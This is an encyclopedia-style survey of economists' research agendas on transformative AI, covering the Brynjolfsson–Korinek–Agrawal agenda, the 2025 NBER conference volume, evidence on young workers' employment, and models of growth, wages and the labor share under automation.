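# Research agendas urging economists to study transformative AI

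## The agenda paper by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since 2024, a group of economists has urged the profession to study it before it arrives. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto lead the group. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), they ask economists to work out how TAI could change growth, incomes and institutions, and to develop the tools for getting the benefits. The paper consists largely of questions and divides the work into nine "Grand Challenges."

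Brynjolfsson had earlier studied why productivity gains from a new technology show up late in the statistics, and Agrawal had studied the economics of machine prediction. Korinek worked on financial crises until 2015, when he turned to AI. He now leads research at Anthropic, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. Anthropic makes the Claude models and has a large stake in the subject.

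### TAI, AGI and the NBER

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Testing a system can show whether it is AGI, but whether it is TAI depends on its effect on the economy. An AI with large gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy if it were very good at research, and an AGI might change little for years if regulation or a shortage of energy or robots held it back.

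In their 2024 draft, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal took their definition of TAI from Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed it in 2016 at the funder Open Philanthropy. They also considered other definitions, including the investor Vinod Khosla's, which is AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. They object that the list of human tasks changes along with the economy. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did for a living in 1800. More recently, the distinction between TAI and AGI has blurred. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, describes a project with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg in which they define thresholds for AGI by the effect each would have on the economy.

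The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which published the agenda as a working paper, is a private, non-profit and non-partisan research network in the United States, founded in 1920. Its working papers, conferences and volumes help determine what economists study. It had done this for AI once before, with its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017 and a 2019 volume, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, which Agrawal edited with Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb. One chapter, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models AI as the automation of both production and research. The literature review in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) still begins its account of growth with that chapter.

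The 2019 volume dealt mainly with narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task well. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek give this as the reason for a new agenda, because general-purpose language models have since appeared and the question is no longer whether AI will matter economically. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already told the 2017 conference that he thought computers would eventually do almost everything people can do. Agrawal read parts of that talk aloud in September 2025, when the three authors opened their own NBER conference.

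### The argument from bottlenecks

The agenda is based on an argument about scarcity that Korinek (2024) set out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, written for the NBER's magazine. The argument's key term is the bottleneck, an input that limits total output because it is scarce and hard to replace.

Before industrialization, land was the bottleneck. Technology hardly improved, and population grew to the limit of what the land could feed. An extra worker on the same land added roughly as much food as that worker ate, so wages were low and landowners were rich.

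Industrialization made labor the scarce input. Economists write output as Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labor and A is the level of technology. Factories could multiply K, and science kept raising A, but the number of workers grew much more slowly. Each worker had more and better equipment, employers competed for workers, and wages rose. Living standards in advanced economies are now about twenty times what they were before industrialization.

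If AI systems and robots could do whatever workers do, L would no longer depend on the number of people, because a firm that needed more labor could build another server farm. The economy could then produce every important input itself, and growth would speed up. In a later lecture, also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek suggests gauging how much by asking how long the robots and server farms would take to double their own number. A doubling every two years would mean growth of about 41 percent a year.

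The same step threatens wages. If a machine can do a job, competition pushes the wage for that job toward the cost of the machine. Until then workers may do well, since better technology and more capital both raise the value of what they produce, and only automation lowers it. Korinek expects the effect of automation to outweigh the other two eventually. Workers would lose the scarcity that made them valuable, and income would go to whoever owned the next bottleneck, perhaps land, raw materials or energy.

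The size of this effect depends on how complete the automation is. If a product takes a hundred steps and machines can do only ninety-nine of them, the last step still limits output, and the people who do it become more valuable. Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20 percent of the economy, so AI confined to a computer would not cause a dramatic takeoff on its own. The economist Daron Acemoglu based his estimate on the tasks that AI is most clearly on course to take over, and found that it would raise growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year. Much of the disagreement between Acemoglu and Korinek is about how many tasks machines will do, and less of it is about what would follow if machines did them all.

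### The argument from timing

Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal argue that economists should start studying TAI now because institutions change slowly. Their 2025 paper describes tax systems, schools, labor law and economics itself as "struggling to keep pace" with AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Their 2024 draft argues at greater length that this kind of technological change tends to be slow at first and then sudden, so research that began only once TAI existed would come too late to be useful.

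The draft supports this with forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. In 2020 the median forecaster there expected a general AI system in 2062. By 2022 the date had moved to 2042, and by late 2024 to 2032. A forecast that shifts thirty years in four is a poor guide to the actual date, but the argument holds if there is a fair chance that TAI comes sooner than institutions could adjust without preparation. Agrawal made the point again in July 2026, when the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) published "We Must Act Now," a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers have signed.

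One reply is that slow institutions are also slow to adopt AI, which gives them more time. The authors leave open how much more, and make it one of their research questions.

### The nine Grand Challenges

The working paper has 21 questions under its nine headings, all of which the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025) reproduced in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*. One question under economic growth, which follows directly from Korinek's argument, is what the main bottlenecks will be. The authors suggest energy, computing power and raw materials as candidates. Under innovation, they ask which fields of discovery TAI would affect most. They suspect the gains may lie between disciplines, since many important inventions combine knowledge from distant fields and few people can master more than one or two.

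The heading on income distribution includes a question about social safety nets. In many countries, pensions, health benefits and unemployment insurance depend on having or having had a job. If wages stopped being most people's main income, these systems would lose their funding and their way of deciding who receives benefits and how much.

On decision-making power, the authors ask whether economic power could end up with a few companies or countries. They cite Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather what shopkeepers, farmers and craftsmen know about their own circumstances. AI makes such knowledge much easier to collect and process, which might weaken a good part of the old case for decentralized markets. The authors add in their draft that people could still lose their liberty to a more efficient center.

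One of the agenda's questions about geoeconomics, the use of economic strength for political ends between states, is how TAI would change the economics of deterrence. Under the heading on information, the question is how a society can reward people for producing reliable information when AI can bury it under content that costs little to produce. Under AI safety, economists are to weigh the benefits of TAI against its dangers, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

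The challenge on well-being is how people would keep a sense of worth if humanity solved "the economic problem" of providing for its needs, as John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. The draft describes a related puzzle that economists could study today. Retired people often report being happier than before, while people who lose their jobs involuntarily become less happy, though neither group works. If money, choice or social expectation explains the difference, policy might be able to give displaced workers something closer to retirement.

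The last challenge, transition dynamics, concerns the move from the present economy to one with TAI. One question is how to limit adjustment costs when the technology advances faster than the skills, organizations and infrastructure it needs.

The 21 questions vary widely in scope. An economist could build a model of safety nets without labor income in a year or two. The only numbered question on geoeconomics covers trade, global security, inequality, political stability and global governance, and no single project could answer it.

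### The proposed methods

The 2024 draft has a chapter on how to do this research. The authors put theory first because TAI has no precedent, so there is no data to study. They want growth models of an AI takeoff, models that connect AI use in single firms to the whole economy, and work on how to tax and share income when labor earns little.

They also want new measures of welfare. Gross domestic product counts goods at their price, so a free service counts for almost nothing however much people value it. Large online experiments can estimate that value by having people choose between keeping a service and taking a sum of money. Task-level studies break occupations into tasks and judge each one separately. One such study of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, covered more than 18,000 tasks and estimated that the model would significantly affect at least half the tasks in 19 percent of US jobs.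 Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal propose extending this approach to hundreds of millions of job postings and résumés.

A newer idea is to fill a simulated economy with AI agents built on language models and test policies on them. This is cheap and fast, but the agents learned their behavior from what people wrote in the existing economy, so they may not show how people would act in a very different one, which is what the researcher wants to know. The draft also covers training robots in simulation, which is useful because data about the physical world are scarce.

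The most practical proposal is a public dashboard of early-warning indicators, such as the capital share, that would show whether explosive growth was coming. Explosive growth means output growing at roughly ten times its industrial-age average, often put at 30 percent a year or more.

National income goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of capital. The owners' part is the capital share, and the workers' part is the labor share. For a long time both stayed roughly constant in the leading economies even as capital per worker grew many times over. A standard textbook model of production with competitive markets gives the condition for this:

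capital share ÷ labor share = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Here K/L is capital per worker, c is a constant, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can swap machines for people. When σ is below 1, adding machines makes workers scarcer and raises the labor share. When σ is 1 the shares do not change, and when it is above 1 the capital share rises. Suppose capital starts with 40 percent of income and capital per worker then doubles. The capital share falls to 25 percent if σ is 0.5 and rises to about 46 percent if σ is 1.5. A capital share that keeps rising as capital per worker grows is a sign that machines are replacing workers more than helping them.

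It is also an indicator of growth, because an economy whose machines can replace workers can grow without more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, find that full automation of production would, by itself, greatly raise growth and lower the labor share. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in a 2021 article and mostly did not find them. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) built a model that turns assumptions about AI's abilities up to 2030 into paths for the labor share, output, wages and unemployment.

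The capital share is a flawed warning sign because it also rises when firms gain market power and raise their prices, even without automation. The warning may also come late. In one simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, almost all the early gains from automation go to labor, and wages collapse only after machines do about 80 percent of tasks. Tracking substitution separately at each link of the AI and robotics supply chain, as the draft suggests, looks like a better way to get a warning, because a change could show up there well before it reached the national accounts.

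### From workshop to publication

The paper grew out of a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. The authors circulated a draft that November, and the NBER issued the revised text as Working Paper 34256 in September 2025. *Communications of the ACM* published it in November 2026 (volume 69, issue 11). The magazine's readers are mostly computer scientists, though the paper is addressed to economists.

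The list grew from 16 questions in the draft to 21 in the working paper. Transition dynamics, which the draft treated as a theme running through everything else, became a challenge with its own questions, and geopolitics became geoeconomics. Many questions about what TAI "will" do became questions about what it "can" or "could" do. The authors also added a question about which objectives people should direct TAI to maximize.

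The definition of TAI changed more. The draft described TAI as a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution but faster, and the authors expected no single indicator to mark a sharp boundary. In the working paper, according to Wladawsky-Berger, they define it as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) to at least three to five times its historical average. In his lecture, Korinek puts technological progress since industrialization at 1.5 to 2 percent a year, so the new threshold would be between 4.5 and 10 percent. Technology would then double every 7 to 16 years instead of every 35 or more. That would be an enormous change, but not necessarily explosive growth.

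Defining TAI with a number makes it easier to test whether TAI has arrived. It also ties the definition to productivity statistics, which the authors consider unreliable for an economy with many free digital services. If TAI arrived, the official figures might miss part of its effect.

### Many questions, few citations

Tom Cunningham, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, has objected that the paper lists many good questions but cites few papers. The 2024 draft supports his objection, since its sections on innovation and geopolitics cite nothing. The draft also doesn't cite Trammell and Korinek's review of growth under TAI, although Korinek co-wrote both papers and Philip Trammell worked on the draft as a research assistant.

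A research agenda can work with few references because, unlike a literature review, it is meant to persuade people to enter a field and give them somewhere to begin. The 2025 paper's list of questions has been useful to at least one other project, since *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an online guide for economists, takes some of its open questions from it. On topics that hardly anyone has studied, such as the economics of meaning without jobs, an agenda may be able to offer only a question.

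But Cunningham's complaint is fair on the subject of growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones had already shown how the effect of AI depends on bottlenecks and on how well machines substitute for people. A newcomer who reads only that bottlenecks are an open question could spend a year rediscovering this. Cunningham criticizes the agenda's execution but shares its aim, and Forbes (2026) lists Cunningham with Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and Korinek as the organizers of "We Must Act Now."

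## The 2025 NBER conference and its volume

Ten months after circulating their draft agenda, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal brought its subject to economists at an NBER conference. It took place at Stanford University on September 18 and 19, 2025, with funding from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft. Authors had 20 minutes to present each paper, another economist had 10 minutes to give prepared comments, and the last 20 minutes were for questions.

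Brynjolfsson opened with his instructions to the authors: "suspend disbelief," assume that a far more capable AI already existed, and work out what it would mean for their research areas. One description he offered of this AI was a "country of geniuses in a data center," a phrase from a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei meant millions of AI systems that match or surpass the best human minds in almost every field and work 10 to 100 times faster than people.

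Economists who doubt that TAI is near can still take part in such an exercise, since they only have to say what would follow if it came. In the introduction to the conference volume, Agrawal and colleagues defend assuming that TAI arrives by arguing that its probability is above zero and its consequences would be very large. However, nobody can yet check the results against data.

### Sixteen chapters in five parts

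The University of Chicago Press publishes the papers as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, with a comment on each of the sixteen chapters. The Portobello Bookshop lists the hardback's publication date as September 21, 2026, a year after the conference.

Part I covers foundations. Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide knowledge workers into routine workers, who apply existing knowledge, and geniuses, who create new knowledge. They find that a sudden supply of artificial geniuses would go largely unused at first, because most firms have arranged their work so that it seldom involves unusual problems, and a genius adds little until managers rearrange it. After that, AI might displace the routine workers entirely and push human geniuses toward ever more novel questions. The other two chapters in this part are by Benjamin Jones, on research, and by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz,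 on what official statistics fail to measure.

In Part II, on markets and firms, Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton study a country that imports its AI from a company with market power. AI can take over workers' jobs there while the seller's high prices reduce what their remaining income can buy, so an AI that raises productivity may still leave the country worse off. Two other chapters deal with AI agents, programs that act in markets on someone's behalf. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding partners and bargaining with them is expensive. In one of the chapters, Peyman Shahidi and four coauthors consider what would happen to firms if agents made both almost free.

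Part III covers labor and human welfare, and includes Pascual Restrepo's model of wages after AGI. The most concrete result in this part comes from Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, who measured how well American workers could cope with losing their jobs to AI. They found that many workers in highly exposed jobs are well placed to adapt, but 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are badly placed.

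One question in the agenda paper was how a society can reward people for producing reliable information. In Part IV, on knowledge and information, Joseph Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet show why AI could make this difficult. If an AI system can read a newspaper's investigation and pass the findings on to everyone, fewer people pay for the newspaper, and it investigates less. In the extreme case, AI transmits information so well that hardly anyone has a reason to produce more of it.

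Part V is about policy. Korinek and Lee Lockwood examine how governments could raise money as income from work shrinks. They describe a first stage in which taxes shift from labor to consumption and a second in which governments tax AI systems directly. In their formula, the best AI tax rate depends on how patient people are, not on how productive the AI is. The volume closes with Charles Jones's estimate of how much to spend on reducing existential risk.

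### Policy without recommendations

NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations, even in the part of the book about policy. An author may show that a consumption tax would lose less revenue than a wage tax if wages collapsed, but may not urge a government to adopt the consumption tax. The editors come close to breaking this rule when they credit Korinek and Lockwood with "concrete policy solutions."

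Several of the same economists also contributed to *The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2*, a collection of 21 essays for a wider public that Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab released in December 2025. According to Project Liberty's announcement, *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"*, Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should preserve their capacity to tax and spend so that they can help displaced workers and keep paying for essential services. Agrawal and Gans write about regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try new products under relaxed rules. Betsey Stevenson, who also has a chapter in the NBER volume, writes about meaning and trust in a society where work has lost its value.

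### Benjamin Jones on bottlenecks in research

Amodei's geniuses would matter most if they greatly sped up science and technology. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) works out how large the speedup could be and finds that even unlimited intelligence may have a modest effect.

His reason is that thinking is only one part of research. To develop a cancer drug, scientists have to identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, find a compound that interferes with it, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. A very intelligent machine can suggest better compounds, but doctors still need to watch patients long enough to see whether the drug works and what harm it does. A regulator then has to approve it, and doctors have to start prescribing it. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank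 in Washington, also emphasizes the barriers to putting ideas into practice.

Suppose a project takes 12 months, with 4 months of data analysis and 8 months of experiments. If AI makes the analysis instantaneous, the project still takes 8 months, so research goes 1.5 times as fast. Further improvements in the AI's analysis won't shorten the project, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If the analysis also used a third of the laboratory's budget, the laboratory can now spend that money on experiments. If spending 50% more on experiments makes them go 1.5 times as fast, they take 5⅓ months, and research goes 2.25 times as fast as it did originally.

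Jones derives the same 2.25 from a general model. He treats the rate of progress as an average over many research tasks, in which a parameter θ (theta) sets how much the weakest tasks drag the average down. At θ = 1 they have no special effect, and improving one task enough can raise the average without limit. The example above corresponds to θ = −1, where the weak tasks dominate. Machines and other non-labor inputs make up about a third of research spending, and making all of them infinitely productive would multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. But these inputs include microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, which AI cannot replace. If AI performs only half of the non-labor tasks, infinite intelligence raises the rate of progress by only 44 percent.

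For a larger gain, AI has to take over work that people do now. Let s be the share of the research budget that goes to machines today, and h the share of today's human tasks that people would keep. At θ = −1, the most that infinitely productive machines could achieve is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [h × (1 − s)]²

With s at one third, the formula gives these upper limits:

| Human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed-up |
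|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25 percent | 4 times |
| 50 percent | 9 times |
| 90 percent | 225 times |

The share of research tasks that machines take over therefore matters more than how intelligent the machines are. Jones defines TAI as AI that makes progress ten times faster, a target the volume's editors suggested. To reach it, machines would have to take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however intelligent they were. The agenda paper by the same editors sets a lower threshold of three to five times the historical growth of productivity. At three times, Jones's formula requires machines to take over only about 13 percent of the tasks, so the required share depends heavily on the definition of TAI.

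But the agenda's threshold applies to the whole economy, where Jones sees a second bottleneck. If AI greatly speeds up progress in software but hardly changes construction or nursing, the slow sectors will limit overall growth, just as slow tasks hold back a research project. He adds that AI could fall far short of TAI and still matter enormously. If it raised productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

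The results depend heavily on θ. In 2019, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that it was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. Their estimates come from comparing people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines. Jones also points to earlier tools. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced nearly that fast. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize but has not made drug design as a whole much faster.

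Each of these tools does one kind of task extremely well, so they are good evidence that excelling at one kind of task achieves little, but weaker evidence about a system that could do most of a researcher's job. Jones allows for this, and expects that superintelligence could greatly speed up pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. His discussant, Bronwyn Hall, gives a reason to be more cautious. Computing transformed parts of particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important work. New instruments can create new tasks for people, so the share of work that machines do may grow more slowly than their abilities would suggest.

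### Whether the authors accepted the assumption

Jones did what Brynjolfsson had asked, and others did so less fully. Cunningham, the METR researcher who criticized the agenda paper for its few citations, attended the conference and judged that about half the papers discussed existing AI. The published volume gives this some support. Coyle and Poquiz write about free digital goods that statisticians already struggle to count, and the 7.2 million people in Manning and Aguirre's paper hold jobs in today's economy.

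Some participants doubted that AI would become so capable, and pointed to things it could not yet do, such as solve ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people can solve by working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Later results have weakened this objection. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*, by Chollet and colleagues, reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored only 3 percent on the second version of the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on that version, according to results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the same results, the model scored 70.3 percent on the third version, released only that March, and 100 percent when run with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

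Cunningham also found that each paper modeled AI differently. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat it as an increase in the number of geniuses, and Benjamin Jones treats it as machines that do more tasks and do them better. Athey and Scott Morton treat it as a product that a country buys from a monopolist, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet as a means of passing on information. Each model suits its paper's question, but the differences make the results hard to combine. A reader can't combine the wage losses from one chapter with the growth from another in a single forecast, because the two chapters may make different assumptions about AI. In their introduction, the editors present the chapters as building on one another, but most of the links they draw are between themes.

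### What existing AI can show

Economists have good reason to study the AI that already exists because they can measure its effects and find out when they were wrong. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They grouped occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, and followed employment in each group up to June 2026.

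They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11 percent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the less exposed ones grew by about 10 percent. This left employment in the exposed group about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. Firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Older workers show no comparable gap. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks.

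Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. Something other than AI may be hurting graduates, or AI itself may be hurting them, since language models are good at the written knowledge that formal education teaches. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. In a summary of the results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

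In January 2026, when the headline figure was still a 16 percent decline, the economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argued in EIG's *Looking for the Ladder* that the diagnosis was flawed. One rival explanation is that interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and made firms cautious about hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked, which makes interest rates a less convincing explanation than they were in January.

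Canadian evidence points to a smaller effect. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI, which agrees with the American finding of no widespread job losses. A later study by the agency conflicts more directly with the American findings. It found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, as reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline. In the United States, employment of young people in such jobs grew, and the two countries may simply differ.

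Measurements of existing AI are less useful as a guide to TAI, as Acemoglu's 2024 growth estimate shows. He estimated that AI would take over a little under 5 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years, cutting the cost of each by about 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent over the decade, or his 0.07 points a year. The arithmetic is sound, but it treats AI as a one-time shock in which machines take over a single batch of tasks. If AI took over another batch of the same size every year, the gain would be about 0.7 percent a year, ten times as much. The estimate also leaves out any speedup in research, the subject of Jones's chapter.

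Acemoglu's estimate was a reasonable reading of the available evidence, nearly all of which concerned the language models of 2023. He and Brynjolfsson have continued the argument in public, and in June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Acemoglu's models still produced much lower productivity estimates than Brynjolfsson's.

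## Three models of an economy with transformative AI

Acemoglu's low estimates assume that machines take over a small share of tasks. Other economists have built models in which machines eventually take over most or all of them. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the end of that process with a small change to the usual formula for output:

Y = A·F(K, L + M)

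M stands for AI systems and robots, and one more machine is exactly as useful as one more worker. The formula does not show how wages change during the transition to such an economy, which Korinek had studied with Donghyun Suh a few months earlier.

### Korinek and Suh on wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh break all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured mainly by the computing power (compute) a machine needs to do each one. Adding numbers takes almost no compute, while walking over uneven ground takes a great deal. As computing improves, automation moves from simple tasks to complex ones. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

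Let Φ (phi) be the share of tasks that machines can do. At the degree of substitution between tasks that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations (σ = 0.5), their formula for output simplifies to:

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

This holds while labor is scarce and people do only what machines cannot. Raising Φ then affects wages in two ways. Plentiful machines replace scarce workers in some tasks, so the economy produces more and each remaining human task becomes more valuable. But the displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The first effect is stronger early on and the second later.

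Labor stops being scarce once K/L falls to Φ/(1 − Φ). At that point a human task has as many workers behind it as an automated task has machines, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. The following figures apply the formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker, where output and wages both start at 1:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
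| 50 percent | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70 percent | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80 percent | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91 percent or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

The wage collapses while there are still tasks that only people can do. If tasks are even harder to substitute for one another (σ = 0.2), Korinek and Suh find that wages fall more steeply, by about 85 percent.

The table holds capital fixed, but automation also makes capital more profitable, so people save and build more of it, which makes workers scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether saving keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, long-run wages grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, if machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year, saving cannot keep up and wages collapse. Once machines can do every task, saving cannot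 prevent the collapse at all.

Under business as usual, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish. Output grows by about 2 percent a year and wages roughly keep pace. The two AGI scenarios assume full automation in 20 years or 5, the ends of a range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave in 2023. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before machines can do every task. In the 5-year scenario, they collapse after about three years. With the chosen parameter values, wages end at a little over a third of their starting level, while output grows by 18 percent a year.

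The growth figure depends more on assumptions about capital than on anything specific to AI. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital yields 50 percent a year. The growth rate is 18 percent, which is that yield minus 10 points for wear and 4 for impatience, then halved because people prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time.

The collapse in wages depends most on whether human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh's argument for a maximum is that the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever. In a fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large batch of tasks but a long tail remains, so wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine. Society could also create such a tail by reserving jobs such as judge and priest for people. Slowing automation to keep wages growing sacrifices little output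 at first, but eventually almost all the output that full automation would have brought.

Korinek and Suh also relax two simplifications. If 10 percent of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If machines automate research as well, technology (A) improves faster and wages recover, because after the collapse the wage equals A. The paper doesn't model both changes together, so it cannot show which effect would be larger.

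### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek returned to scenarios at Anthropic in September 2026, with Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. Their scenarios stop at 2030 and leave out advances in robotics, so AI directly affects only cognitive occupations such as management, sales and office work. Displaced workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and a software engineer may take a long time to retrain as an electrician.

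In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, slightly more than Acemoglu's estimate implies. It is 8.3 percent higher in the substantial scenario and 32 percent higher in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and annual GDP growth reaches 15 percent. The labor share drops from 60 percent to 45 percent, and unemployment among cognitive workers approaches 20 percent.

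Even so, wages fall only in cognitive occupations, where they end up 11.5 percent lower than without AI. Wages in other occupations are 34 percent higher, because the economy still needs people for physical work. If the labor share would otherwise have stayed at 60 percent, total labor income in 2030 is almost the same as it would have been without AI (1.32 × 45/60 = 0.99), and nearly all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. This is partly because the supply of capital adjusts slowly. In the model's long run, when there is time to build more machines and for workers to change jobs, wages typically rise.

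Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The model's inputs include the share of cognitive work AI can do and how fast firms adopt it, so the 15 percent is only as plausible as those inputs. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about these inputs, and the median answers produced a result close to the substantial scenario. Faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity in all three scenarios because physical tasks hold it back, much as in Benjamin Jones's chapter. Korinek and colleagues call this a probable lower bound because they leave out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

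### Restrepo on wages after AGI

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) looks much further ahead. He assumes that machines can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. If a machine is worse than a human therapist, for example, he assumes that enough extra compute can make up for it. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

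Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, which an earlier draft called accessory work, does not have to expand. His examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics.

Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, even where people are relatively good at it. Suppose people grew all the food and machines did everything else. Compute would keep growing while the number of farmers stayed the same, so food would become expensive enough relative to other goods that using compute for farming would be profitable too.

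Let Q be the economy's compute, and H the compute it would take to replace every worker. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Here A is the output from one more unit of compute. A worker's wage is A times the compute needed to replace that worker, and the labor share is H ÷ (Q + H).

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a unit of compute produces $2 of output an hour, and replacing an accountant takes 20 units. The accountant then earns $40 an hour. At $50, employers would rent compute instead, and at $30, they would compete to hire accountants and free their compute for other work. With 100 accountants, total wages are $4,000 an hour. If the economy has 2,000 units of compute, output is $8,000 an hour and labor receives half of it. With 198,000 units, output is $400,000 an hour and labor receives 1 percent, although each accountant still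 earns $40 an hour.

People may still do supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the compute to replace them would cost. If their wages rose above that cost, firms would automate their jobs too.

Judging by Restrepo's own figures, the labor share could take a long time to fall. He puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, and that of one human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would have roughly 100,000 to 10 million times the capacity of all the computers. If replacing a worker took as much compute as a brain uses, labor would still receive nearly all income when AGI arrived. The fall in the labor share depends on compute growing enormously after that, and Restrepo cites an estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second.

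Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up poorer than they were before any automation, because they could always set up a zone without AGI, produce as before and earn the old wages. This requires labor and compute to be the only scarce inputs, since the zone would otherwise have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their comment on the chapter, point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so a comparison with an economy that has no automation reveals little about whether workers would gain from today's starting point. In the table above for Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 1 both before automation and at the end, so workers who start with no automation lose nothing overall, but those who start at the 70 percent row lose almost four fifths of their pay. Thompson and colleagues add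 that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

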